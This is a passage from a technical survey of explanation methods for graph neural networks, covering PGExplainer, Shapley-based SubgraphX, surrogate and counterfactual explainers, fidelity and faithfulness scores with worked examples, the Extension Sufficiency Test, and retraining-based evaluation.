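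Schnake and colleagues also compared methods by adding nodes in order of relevance, to see how fast the output rose, and by removing the least relevant nodes, to see how little the output changed. GNN-LRP had the best result, alone or tied, in 13 of 14 combinations of network and test, although GNNExplainer was often close and won one of the tests on a sentiment classifier. The comparison scored a set of nodes by summing the scores of its parts, which suits relevance scores better than mask values because only relevance scores add up to the output.

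### PGExplainer

PGExplainer, a method by Luo and colleagues, trains one small neural network on many predictions and then uses it to score the edges of any graph, so it does not need to optimise a new mask for every prediction.

The trained GNN first computes the final vector $z_i$ of every node. For each edge, the explainer network takes the vectors of the two endpoints and outputs a number:

$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i; z_j])$$

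In node classification, the input also includes the vector of the node whose label needs explaining. The sigmoid of $\omega_{ij}$ is the probability of keeping the edge. To sample a graph, the method draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 for each edge and computes

$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\big((\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij})/\tau\big)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close each edge value is to 0 or 1. If $\omega_{ij} = 2$, the probability of keeping the edge is 0.88. A draw of $\epsilon = 0.1$ then gives an edge value of 0.45 at $\tau = 1$, but 0.12 at $\tau = 0.1$. Low temperatures reduce the problem of fractional edges, and the formula is still smooth enough for gradient descent.

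The GNN then makes a prediction from the sampled graph. The loss is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the original one, summed over samples and over all graphs in the training set, plus size and entropy penalties like GNNExplainer's. Gradient descent updates only the explainer network. Luo and colleagues also propose a penalty that applies only when an explanation exceeds a chosen number of edges and another that favours connected explanations, but they left both out of their comparison with other methods.

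An edge's score reflects what the explainer network has learned about similar edges across its training graphs. In graph classification, two edges whose endpoints have identical vectors must get the same score, even if one is redundant in its graph. Luo and colleagues reported AUCs up to 24.7% higher than the best baseline's for graph classification and up to 13.0% higher for node classification.

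### Shapley values and subgraph search

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are parts of the graph, and the payoff $f(S)$ is the network's output when only the parts in $S$ are present. The value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $P$ is the set of all players. If the parts join one by one in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The value is thus the average amount by which part $i$ raises the output when it joins. The values of all players add up to the output with everything present minus the output with nothing present.

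*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses the Shapley value to score whole subgraphs. Its method, SubgraphX, treats a candidate subgraph as one player and every other node within $L$ hops as a separate player, where $L$ is the number of layers in the network. To leave a node out, the method sets all its features to 0 but keeps it in the graph. A tree search starts from the full graph and prunes nodes step by step, favoring branches that have produced high scores. It returns the highest-scoring connected subgraph it finds within a size limit.

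The search is slow. On molecules with about 25 atoms, SubgraphX took 78 seconds per graph, even with only 100 sampled coalitions for each score. Enumerating all coalitions took more than ten hours. GNNExplainer took 16 seconds per graph. PGExplainer took 0.02 seconds after 362 seconds of training, so its total time is lower than GNNExplainer's after about two dozen graphs. SubgraphX did much better than both when Yuan and colleagues removed each explanation and measured the drop in output, but that test is close to what SubgraphX optimises.

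GraphSVX, another Shapley method, treats individual nodes and features as the players. It estimates their Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to the network's outputs on randomly masked inputs.

### Local surrogate models

A surrogate method fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input and takes the explanation from that model. The survey by Yuan and colleagues describes two such methods that use very different data.

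GraphLIME explains node classification by scoring features. Its data are the nodes near the target, together with the network's predictions for them. It fits a model called HSIC Lasso:

$$\min_{\beta \ge 0}\ \frac12\Big\|\bar L - \sum_k \beta_k \bar K^{(k)}\Big\|_F^2 + \rho\sum_k \beta_k$$

The matrix $\bar K^{(k)}$ records how similar each pair of nodes is in feature $k$, and $\bar L$ records how similar their predictions are. The penalty $\rho$ pushes most weights to 0. A feature gets a high weight $\beta_k$ if nodes with similar values of that feature also get similar predictions. GraphLIME doesn't change the graph, so a feature that is only correlated with the real reason for the predictions can also get a high weight. It also doesn't score nodes or edges.

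PGM-Explainer does intervene. It repeatedly perturbs the features of randomly chosen nodes and records which nodes it perturbed and how the prediction responded. It then keeps the nodes with the strongest statistical dependence and fits a Bayesian network, which writes the joint probability of the recorded variables as a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_i P\big(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i\big)$$

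A node is important if perturbing it makes a changed prediction more likely, averaged over the perturbations in the sample. Edges get no scores.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual method looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction. If it can only delete edges, the problem is

$$\min_{D \subseteq E} |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad \Phi(G \setminus D) \ne \Phi(G)$$

where $E$ is the set of edges, $D$ is the set to delete, and $\Phi(G)$ is the predicted class. The result is a set of edges rather than a ranking. CF-GNNExplainer, which explains node classification, searches for this set by repeatedly adjusting a matrix that marks edges for deletion.

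Newer methods can also add edges. In *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026) illustrate the benefit with a network of known drug interactions. A classifier may predict that two drugs are safe together, but would predict a reaction if one of them also interacted with a third drug. Methods that only score or delete existing edges can't identify that interaction, because it isn't in the graph.

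### Two motifs, either of which is enough

Suppose a network predicts a class if motif A or motif B is present, and a graph contains both. Let $a$ and $b$ be gates on the two motifs, and let the class score be

$$f(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

For gates between 0 and 1, this equals $a+b$, capped at 1. The score is 1 when either or both motifs are present, and 0 when neither is.

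Deleting motif A or motif B alone does not change the output, because the other motif is still there. The gradient is also 0 for both motifs. These results are correct, because the output does not depend on either motif when the other is present.

Shapley values average each motif's contribution over the orders in which A and B can be added. Whichever motif is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each gets one half. Integrated Gradients also gives each motif one half, because the gradient for each is 1 along the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 along the second half.

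Each motif scores one half when the two motifs are the players. In SubgraphX, the candidate is one player, but each node of the other motif is a separate player. Suppose A is the candidate, and B has five nodes and the network recognises it only when all five are present. A then contributes nothing only if all five join before it, which happens in one sixth of the orders, so A scores 5/6, or 0.83. If A also has five nodes, B scores the same when it is the candidate. If the motifs are more than $L$ hops apart, SubgraphX blanks the other motif in every sample, and each motif scores 1.

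**Relevance propagation.** With both motifs present, the network computes its score as $2 - 1$. The second neuron contains a constant, $-1$, and the result depends on whether that constant receives a share of the relevance. If it doesn't, each motif gets one half. If it does, each motif gets

$$\frac{2\gamma(1+\gamma)}{(1+2\gamma)^2}$$

and the constant gets the rest. This is 0 for $\gamma = 0$ and 0.48 for $\gamma = 2$. The scores thus depend on how the network computes "or". Integrated Gradients gives the same result for any two networks that compute the same function.

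**Masks.** For GNNExplainer, the motifs are like the two redundant edges in the previous section. With a size penalty $\lambda$ below 1, all masks with $a + b = 1$ are equally good. An entropy penalty breaks the tie in favour of A or B, depending on the random start. The resulting mask correctly identifies one smallest part of the graph that is enough for the prediction.

When motifs A and B are far apart, PGExplainer tends to keep both if some of its training graphs contain only A and others contain only B. At that distance, A's node vectors are the same whether or not B is present, so the explainer network must give A's edges the same scores in both cases. It has to keep A in the graphs without B, so it tends to keep A in the graphs with B too. The same holds for B. If every training graph contains both motifs, the network can learn to drop the same one in every graph.

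**Surrogates.** Suppose a linear model is fitted to random deletions of whole motifs. Both motifs get a weight of 0.5 if each is absent half the time, but only 0.1 if each is absent one time in ten, because the other motif is then usually there to preserve the prediction. Each weight is the correct average effect for its sample. GraphLIME can't be used here because it scores only features.

A counterfactual method that deletes edges must break both motifs to change the prediction. If deleting one edge is enough to break a motif, the smallest change deletes one edge from each.

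| Method | Motif A | Motif B | What the answer correctly describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one motif | 0 | 0 | The effect of losing this motif while the other remains |
| Shapley values, with the motifs as players | 0.5 | 0.5 | An equal division of the class score |
| SubgraphX, with nearby five-node motifs | 0.83 | 0.83 | The average gain from adding this motif to a random set of other nodes |
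| Mask with size and entropy penalties | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | A smallest part that preserves the prediction |
| Counterfactual by deletion | Break | Break | A smallest change that removes the prediction |

If the network instead requires both motifs, several of these answers reverse. Deleting either motif lowers the score from 1 to 0, a mask has to keep both, and a counterfactual has to break only one. But Shapley values and Integrated Gradients still give each motif one half, so equal Shapley values for two nitro groups don't show whether removing one of them would change the prediction. A mask together with a counterfactual would distinguish the two cases.

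### How the methods rank

Longa and colleagues tested twelve explainers on eight architectures and six synthetic datasets. They measured plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with the planted pattern, and fidelity, which depends on how the output changes when the network receives only the explanation or, in tasks on whole graphs, only the rest of the graph.

| | Graph classification | Node classification |
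|---|---|---|
| Best average rank across architectures | SubgraphX on both measures | GNNExplainer on both measures |
| Best single result, plausibility | Edge gradients | Grad-CAM |
| Best single result, fidelity | Integrated Gradients on edges | GNNExplainer |
| Best family, plausibility | Perturbation | Gradient |
| Best family, fidelity | Generation | Gradient |

The ranking of families can mislead because it depends heavily on individual methods. The "generation" family contains only one, RG-Explainer, which builds a subgraph by reinforcement learning. In node classification, GNNExplainer had the best average rank, but its family, perturbation, ranked below the gradient methods, partly because PGExplainer, another perturbation method, did very poorly. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, reported gains for PGExplainer on the same task.

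How easily a network can be explained also depends on its architecture. For graph classification, GCN was the easiest to explain and GIN the hardest. Longa and colleagues could not fully account for the difference, but they suggest that developers may have tuned most explainers on GCN. They also excluded networks with a training accuracy below 95%, which removed GAT and GraphSAGE from three of the four graph-classification datasets. GraphSAGE is an architecture that combines a node's vector with an average of its neighbours' vectors.

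For each combination of dataset, network and explainer, the ranking uses only the class with the best score. This hides a problem in Longa and colleagues' Grid-House dataset, where graphs of one class contain a grid or a house and graphs of the other contain both. The networks seemed to learn to detect the combination and treat the other class as a default. A graph with only a grid may then get its label because it has no house, and scores on its existing edges cannot show that. Longa and colleagues consider explanations of such default classes useless and potentially misleading.

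Explanations can contradict each other and still score almost equally well. In another task, the networks had to count star-shaped patterns. For a GIN on graphs with two stars, CAM always gave the centre of a star the highest importance, while Integrated Gradients on nodes gave it low importance. The two methods had almost the same plausibility and fidelity.

No method was consistently best either when Villia and colleagues compared six counterfactual methods on success rate, speed, size of the change and quality of the edits. On a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain, CF², which only deletes edges, flipped the prediction for 22% of graphs, with about two deletions on average. D4Explainer, which uses a generative model, flipped 90%, but with more than ten edits. It took about 31 hours to train on the largest text dataset, compared with 14 seconds for RSGG-CE,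 another generative method.

In node classification, CF-GNNExplainer flipped every prediction on three of four datasets, with one to three deletions on average. On Tree-Cycles, however, it succeeded for only 39% of nodes, while D4Explainer succeeded for all of them.

Villia and colleagues also ran a baseline that tried all combinations of up to two deletions and two additions. On BA-2Motifs, a dataset of random graphs with either a house or a five-node cycle attached, a single edit was always enough to flip the prediction. The five specialised methods needed between 4 and 37 edits on average when they succeeded. The changes these methods find are sufficient to flip a prediction, but they can be much larger than necessary.

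## Faithfulness as sufficiency and necessity

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the network used to reach its prediction. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they test two consequences. If the explanation contains everything the network used, changing the rest of the graph should not change the output. If it contains nothing superfluous, changing any part of it should change the output. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) defines these ideas strictly. An explanation is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph affects the output, strictly necessary if every change to the explanation does, and strictly faithful if it is both. In practice, researchers compute scores from only a few of these changes.

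### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with the pattern that people believe is the right reason, but it can be plausible without being faithful. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them*, demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits converted to graphs. They coloured two patches of each image according to its class, then trained two self-explaining networks to classify the images while highlighting only the digit. The explanations matched the digit almost perfectly. But when the patches were given the colours of other classes, accuracy fell from about 100% to 0.1% for one network and 3.4% for the other, so both relied heavily on patches that their explanations left out.

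An explanation method is stable if it gives nearly the same explanation on repeated runs or for nearly identical graphs. Stability doesn't imply faithfulness either. A method that ranks edges by their distance from the target node is perfectly stable, but it would give the same ranking for an untrained network. Conversely, a method that alternates between two redundant motifs from run to run is unstable, even though each motif is sufficient.

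### Four scores on one set of numbers

Let $R$ be the explanation subgraph, $G \setminus R$ the rest of the graph, and $\hat y$ the class that the network predicts for the whole graph $G$. The two fidelity scores in their probability-based form are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = \big|P(\hat y \mid G) - P(\hat y \mid G\setminus R)\big|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = \big|P(\hat y \mid G) - P(\hat y \mid R)\big|$$

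Fidelity+ measures necessity by how much the model's prediction changes when the explanation is removed, so a high value is good. Fidelity− measures sufficiency by how much the prediction changes when only the explanation is kept, so a low value is good.

Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, a framework for comparing explainers, use a label-based form instead. Over $N$ predictions, it counts how often the predicted class changes:

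$$\mathrm{fid}_+ = 1 - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\,G\setminus R} = \hat y_i\big], \qquad \mathrm{fid}_- = 1 - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\,R} = \hat y_i\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the superscript shows which part of the graph the network received. Their characterization score combines the two as a weighted harmonic mean:

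$$\mathrm{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{fid}_+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1-\mathrm{fid}_-}}$$

With equal weights, this score is low whenever either component is low.

The unfaithfulness score, despite its name, measures only sufficiency. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's class probabilities on the original graph and those on a graph $G'$, in which all features outside the explanation are 0:

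$$\mathrm{Unf} = \sum_c P(c \mid G)\,\log \frac{P(c \mid G)}{P(c \mid G')}$$

It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

Suppose an explainer has processed four molecules, and the network gives these probabilities (invented for this example) to the class it originally predicted. There are two classes, and for simplicity, assume that setting the other features to 0 has the same effect as removing the rest of the molecule.

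| Molecule | Whole graph | Explanation only | Rest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Removing the explanation changes the probabilities by 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.40, for an average Fidelity+ of 0.30. It changes the predicted class only for C and D, so the label-based Fidelity+ is 0.50. The other scores are calculated the same way.

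| Score | Probability-based | Label-based |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity+ (higher is better) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Fidelity− (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Characterization, equal weights (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Unfaithfulness (lower is better) | 0.04 | – |

The two forms also disagree about individual molecules. On B, keeping only the explanation lowers the original probability by 0.20, the largest drop of the four, but the predicted label stays the same, so the explanation gets a perfect label-based Fidelity−. On C, the probability drops by only 0.10, but this takes it below the threshold of 0.5, so the explanation counts as a complete failure under the label-based form. Papers call both forms "fidelity", so readers need to know which form was used to interpret a reported value of 0.3.

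GraphFramEx also has a "phenomenon" version, which compares predictions with the true label rather than the network's own. With two classes, the "phenomenon" and "model" versions give an explanation the same fidelity scores, because any change in the predicted label turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. With more classes, only the "model" version counts a switch from one wrong label to another as a change.

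### Sufficient explanations are easier to find

Amara and colleagues used these scores to compare twelve explainers on node classification, with ten edges per explanation. On ten public datasets, most methods found explanations that were close to sufficient, but few found necessary ones. The four settings combined the model or phenomenon version with weighted or unweighted edges. Only three methods had a Fidelity+ above 0.6 in at least one setting: a plain gradient method, Occlusion (which deletes one edge at a time), and Distance (which ranks edges by how close they are to the target node).

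Redundancy may explain part of this gap, since either of two redundant motifs is sufficient but neither is necessary. A high score also proves little about the explainer. Distance scores well even though its ranking doesn't depend on the trained network, because deleting the edges nearest a node cuts off most of its incoming messages.

The gradient method had the best overall characterization score on the public datasets. On a graph of eBay transactions, where the task was to explain correctly detected frauds, GNNExplainer was by far the best and found explanations that were both sufficient and necessary. Scores were generally lower for wrong predictions than for correct ones, so an average over both depends partly on the network's accuracy.

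### Why the scores are not interchangeable

Azzolin and colleagues (2025) show that the existing scores share a template. Each measures how much the output changes when the graph is altered in specified ways that leave either the explanation or the rest of the graph intact. The scores differ in which alterations they allow and how they measure the change in output. Robust Fidelity, for example, deletes a random subset of edges rather than all of them.

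They prove that the choice of changes can move a sufficiency score from perfect to the worst possible. Suppose an explanation is perfectly sufficient under one set of changes, and some other graph contains the same explanation but gets the opposite prediction. A second set consisting only of that graph then gives the explanation the worst possible score. This proves only that such a set exists, and nobody would choose one so extreme by accident. But the scores in common use are computed on almost entirely different graphs, because blanking features, deleting all the remaining edges and deleting a random few of them produce sets with little or no overlap.

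Their experiments give mixed evidence on how much this matters. On graphs whose class depends on an attached motif, they measured the sufficiency of the built-in explanations of three networks, LECI, GSAT and CIGA. When they replaced the part of each graph outside the explanation with the same part of another graph, LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78. When they deleted random edges instead, LECI scored 82 and GSAT 84. The ranking changed, but the differences were about as large as the variation between training runs. The source of the graphs had a much larger effect. CIGA scored 65 and came last on graphs like those in its training data, but scored 85 and came first on graphs with a different base structure. On a dataset of coloured digits, the ranking stayed the same throughout.

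Faithfulness scores also depend on how the change in a network's output is measured. If the probabilities for three classes go from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the probability-based Fidelity− is 0, because the predicted class's probability hasn't changed, but the divergence is 0.42. Azzolin and colleagues recommend the divergence, which is stricter, when the ranking of all classes matters, and consider the looser measures adequate when only the top prediction does. They also warn that a bank, for instance, could make its explanations look faithful by choosing a lenient score and not disclosing the choice.

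### What necessity scores miss

An explanation should not include edges that the network ignores. Amara and colleagues write that overly large explanations will not be necessary, but Fidelity+ doesn't penalise them. Azzolin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a line of nodes and a one-layer network, in which only the first node's neighbour can influence its prediction. One explanation contains just the edge between them, and another contains the whole line. Removing either explanation cuts the first node off from its neighbour, so both get the same Fidelity+.

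In the extreme case, an explanation includes the entire graph. Its Fidelity− is then 0, because nothing is missing. If the network predicts another class for a blank graph, the explanation's label-based Fidelity+ is 1, and its characterization score is a perfect 1. Comparing explanations at a fixed size, such as the ten edges in GraphFramEx, prevents this.

Random deletion doesn't solve the problem if each edge has a fixed chance of removal. With a 30% chance, an important edge is deleted in 30% of samples, however many useless edges surround it. Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of edges from the explanation. If one edge matters and each sample deletes one edge, the chance of deleting the important one is 1/2 in an explanation with two edges and 1/10 in one with ten. They set the number from the average graph size in the dataset, because a number proportional to the explanation's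 own size would again make the chance the same however many useless edges it contained.

When GSAT's explanations grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, Robust Fidelity+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while the fixed-number score fell from 54 to 34.

### Why a perfect explanation can be uninformative

A perfect faithfulness score may seem like the obvious goal. Azzolin and colleagues prove that for one class of networks, the only explanation that achieves it is the entire input. The argument has five premises:

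1. The network is injective, meaning that any change to the part of the graph that feeds a prediction changes the output probabilities, if only slightly.
2. For a node's prediction, that part is the $L$-hop neighbourhood, provided that each layer combines only neighbouring nodes. For a whole graph's prediction, it is the whole graph.
3. Strict sufficiency allows no change in the output at all when the rest of the graph changes.
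4. The score registers any difference in the probabilities. With two classes, both the divergence and the change in the predicted class's probability do so.
5. The allowed changes can remove or alter parts of the graph but not add new ones.

Suppose an explanation of a molecule's label leaves out one bond. The network uses that bond in its prediction, so deleting it changes the output probabilities and therefore the score, which means the explanation is not strictly sufficient. The same reasoning applies to every bond and atom, so only the whole molecule can be a strictly sufficient explanation. It is sufficient because nothing outside it can change, and strictly necessary because every change inside it affects the output. This result is the same whatever the network has learned, so it doesn't show how this particular network works.

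The injectivity premise is the most demanding. A GIN layer can preserve the exact count of each kind of neighbour, but the proof requires every difference to be preserved through to the output. A network that caps its score once one of two motifs is present violates this premise, because removing the second motif doesn't change the score. Azzolin and colleagues mention work that questions whether a trained network can be injective. The theorem thus describes a limiting case that real networks may only approach.

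The conclusion also depends on counting tiny changes. If deleting a distant carbon atom lowers a probability from 0.900 to 0.899, strict sufficiency requires including that atom in the explanation, but a tolerance of 0.01 doesn't. The proof also fails for label-based scores, because a small shift in probability usually leaves the predicted class the same. Allowing additions doesn't make strict faithfulness easier to achieve, because someone could add a pattern typical of the other class, and there might then be no strictly faithful explanation.

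The theorem is a reason not to aim for a perfect score, but it doesn't make measuring faithfulness pointless. Azzolin and colleagues note that explanations can still be informative if they are faithful enough and smaller than the full input. A sufficiency score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the explanation.

### Self-explaining networks that hide their reasons

In a self-explaining network, an extractor selects a subgraph for the classifier to use, but information from the rest of the graph often leaks in. Without that leakage, a small explanation could in principle be strictly faithful. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tried several fixes, with mixed results. Letting only the explanation contribute to the final pooling step improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases, but forcing importance scores to be exactly 0 or 1 cut GSAT's accuracy on one motif dataset from 92%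 to 53%.

Closing these leaks would not be enough, because the extractor processes the whole graph. It can compute the label and pass it to the classifier through its choice of subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in which each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. The task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes and selects the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise. The classifier then only has to map violet to "more blue" and green to "not more blue".

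Every prediction is correct, but the green and violet nodes occur in every graph and carry no information about the label. A user who sees them highlighted learns nothing about the counting that determines the label. Another network could swap the two colours and predict the label equally well.

The paper proves that solutions of this kind minimise the expected training loss of five self-explaining designs, including GSAT and SMGNN. SMGNN's loss is the sum of a classification error, a penalty for the size of the explanation and a penalty for scores between 0 and 1. The green–violet solution makes no errors, uses only one node and gives every node a score of exactly 0 or 1, so no other non-empty explanation can have a lower loss. The proof assumes an extractor that makes such all-or-nothing choices, and it shows that the solution exists, not that training will find it.

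Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, SMGNN and a third design, DIR, with settings that encouraged small explanations. Some networks arrived at uninformative explanations without any manipulation. On the digit graphs, SMGNN was 87% accurate but tended to highlight background pixels, while GSAT highlighted the digits. In one run on the coloured nodes, DIR selected the violet node for one class and roughly a single blue node for the other. The outcome depends on the architecture, the dataset and the random start, and the pressure towards small explanations probably made the failures more common.

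### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Azzolin and colleagues also tested whether existing scores could detect explanations known to be unfaithful. To produce such explanations, they trained networks to highlight chosen parts of the graph that were irrelevant to the task, such as punctuation marks in a sentence, while still predicting the correct label. The training succeeded in almost every case, with little or no loss of accuracy.

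Existing scores can miss such explanations because each one covers only a narrow range of changes. In the counting example, deleting edges has no effect, since the answer depends on the number of nodes. Fidelity− keeps only the green node. With no red or blue nodes left, blue is not in the majority, so the prediction stays the same and the green node looks sufficient. Necessity scores don't help, because the classifier does respond to the highlighted node, although only as a code for the label.

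The proposed alternative, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), considers every graph that contains the explanation and lies within the original graph:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big)$$

Here $f$ gives the network's output for a graph, and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. There are far too many such graphs to check, so the method samples them. It always keeps the explanation, keeps each other node with probability one half, and then keeps each remaining edge with the same probability. It runs the network on each sample and reports the largest change in output rather than the average, because averaging could hide one large change among many small ones.

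Suppose a graph has three red nodes and two blue ones, and the explanation is the green node. In a sample that keeps the green, violet and blue nodes but drops the red ones, blue nodes outnumber red ones. The prediction changes, so the green node wasn't sufficient.

In the main comparison, a sufficiency score rejected an explanation if at least one of the score's allowed changes altered the prediction or, in some cases, made it highly uncertain. Fidelity+, which measures necessity, instead rejected an explanation if removing it left the prediction unchanged. Scores based on sampling were limited to 50 samples. The table gives the percentage of planted explanations rejected, as a range over the three network designs.

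| Dataset | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Random edge deletion outside the explanation | Swapping the rest of the graph | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| Digits | 65–93 | 38–58 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Mutagenicity | 21–70 | 4–5 | 70–75 | 99 | 94–97 |
| Sentences | 8–51 | 9–44 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

EST was the only score that never failed badly. Each of the others rejected fewer than a third of the planted explanations for at least one design on at least one dataset. They did well on some datasets, though, and the score based on swapping the rest of the graph did slightly better than EST on Mutagenicity.

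EST still missed about half of the planted explanations on the coloured nodes, perhaps partly because it samples nodes at random. With three red nodes and two blue ones, keeping each with probability one half reverses the majority in 19% of samples. With 60 red and 20 blue, the majority reverses in fewer than two samples per million, so a set of 50 samples would almost never include a reversal. Drawing more samples raised the rejection rate for GSAT to about 65%.

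A score that uses more kinds of change will also tend to reject more explanations, including good ones, because a subgraph can alter a prediction simply by being unlike the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a misleading explanation that passes. Their results suggest that false alarms need not be common. On the digits, GSAT's explanations covered the digit and some background, and EST rejected only 2% of them.

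EST does not detect superfluous content in an explanation. On the sentences, GSAT gave almost every word the same high score, so its explanation was the whole sentence. EST rejected none of these explanations because there were no words outside them to remove.

### What carries over to post-hoc methods

The 2025 paper's theoretical results about scores apply to post-hoc explanations, because the scores can be computed from only a graph, a subgraph and the network's outputs. The theorem about injective networks is directly about ordinary GNNs, the kind that post-hoc methods explain. But the experiments used networks with built-in explanations, so they don't show how much the choice of score would affect a ranking of post-hoc methods such as GNNExplainer and SubgraphX.

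The 2026 theorem concerns only self-explaining networks. Its green–violet code works because training adjusts the extractor and the classifier together. A post-hoc explainer is applied to a network that is already trained and makes its predictions without the explanation, so joint training can't produce a code shared by the two.

Post-hoc methods can still produce explanations that are just as incomplete. In the counting task of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, GNNExplainer kept one black edge to explain the answer "more black than blue", although the network had to count both colours. This explanation scores well on Fidelity− because a graph with one black edge and no blue ones gives the same answer. EST would also test graphs that contain this edge and two blue ones, where the answer changes, so it could give the explanation a poor score.

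The definition of EST doesn't require a built-in extractor, so researchers could apply it unchanged to post-hoc explanations. Azzolin and colleagues tested it only on self-explaining networks, so it is unclear how many useful post-hoc explanations it would reject. It could reject many, because GNNExplainer and similar methods look for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction by itself, while EST also requires the prediction to stay the same when any portion of the rest is added back.

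## What it means to remove an edge

Most faithfulness scores are calculated by deleting part of a graph and comparing the network's outputs before and after. This comparison is informative only if the network responds sensibly to the altered graph, which it may not. It also assumes that "removing an edge" is a single operation, but the phrase can mean more than one.

### Altered graphs are unlike the training graphs

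Fidelity− tests a network on a fragment of a graph, although the network was trained on whole graphs. A nitro group has three atoms joined by two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, while the average molecule in the Mutagenicity dataset has about 30 atoms. A network that has never trained on a two-bond molecule may give almost any output for one. This difference between the graphs a model is trained on and those it is tested on is called distribution shift.

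Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, constructed a classifier that requires both a pattern and a minimum number of edges. In a simplified version, a network predicts "mutagenic" if a molecule contains a nitro group and has at least ten bonds. If every training molecule has more than ten bonds, the nitro group alone determines every label in the training set. But the nitro group by itself has too few bonds, so the network predicts "not mutagenic" for it, and the correct explanation gets the worst possible label-based Fidelity−. Adding eight arbitrary bonds to the explanation would give it a perfect score.

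Real networks show the same problem. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) deliberately deleted edges in the wrong order, starting with those outside the annotated pattern. Accuracy fell before the deletions reached the pattern, though it should have held if only the pattern mattered. This happened both on random graphs with planted houses or grids and on a set of 2,951 molecules. On graphs made from images of the digits 0 and 1, an explanation that reversed the annotations even scored best on the usual fidelity measure.

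The network's output on a strange graph shows how the network handles damaged inputs, but it is a mistake to use that output to judge what the network relies on when the graph is intact.

### Retraining on altered graphs

GInX-Eval adapts the network to the altered graphs. An explainer first scores the edges of every graph. At each removal level $t$, from 10% upwards in steps of 10 percentage points, the procedure deletes that fraction of top-scoring edges from the training and test graphs. It then fine-tunes the original network on the reduced training graphs, which means that training continues from the existing parameters, and measures the error on the reduced test graphs:

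$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{1}\big[f_t(G_i \setminus R_i^t) = y_i\big]$$

Here $R_i^t$ contains the deleted edges of graph $G_i$, $y_i$ is the true label, and $f_t$ is the network fine-tuned at level $t$. A high value means that the deleted edges carried information that the network couldn't recover from the rest. A companion score rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first:

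$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\dots,0.8} (1-t)\,\big(\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1)-\mathrm{GInX}(t)\big)$$

If removing the first tenth of the edges raises the error from 0.05 to 0.40 and it stays there as more are removed, EdgeRank is 0.35. If the same rise happens only between 50% and 60% of edges removed, EdgeRank is 0.175.

With fine-tuning, deleting the edges outside the annotated pattern no longer reduced accuracy, so the earlier drop did come from distribution shift. The networks also needed surprisingly few edges. On the molecules, accuracy was still about 85% after half the edges were deleted at random, compared with about 91% on intact graphs.

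Amara and colleagues found that deleting random edges did more damage than deleting those chosen by Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients or Occlusion. GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer did about as well as random choice. This contradicts several rankings based on ordinary fidelity, which place gradient methods near the top. But random deletion is an odd baseline here, because on four of the five datasets with annotations it did about as much damage as deleting the annotated edges. Even a perfect explainer might not have clearly beaten it.

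A more basic objection is that GInX-Eval evaluates a fine-tuned network rather than the one the explainer explained. Suppose motifs A and B each predict the label, but the original network has learned to recognise only A. Deleting A ruins its predictions. A fine-tuned network can learn to use B instead, so its accuracy recovers and A looks uninformative, although the original network depended on it entirely. The score measures how much information about the label remains in the altered dataset, not what the original network used.

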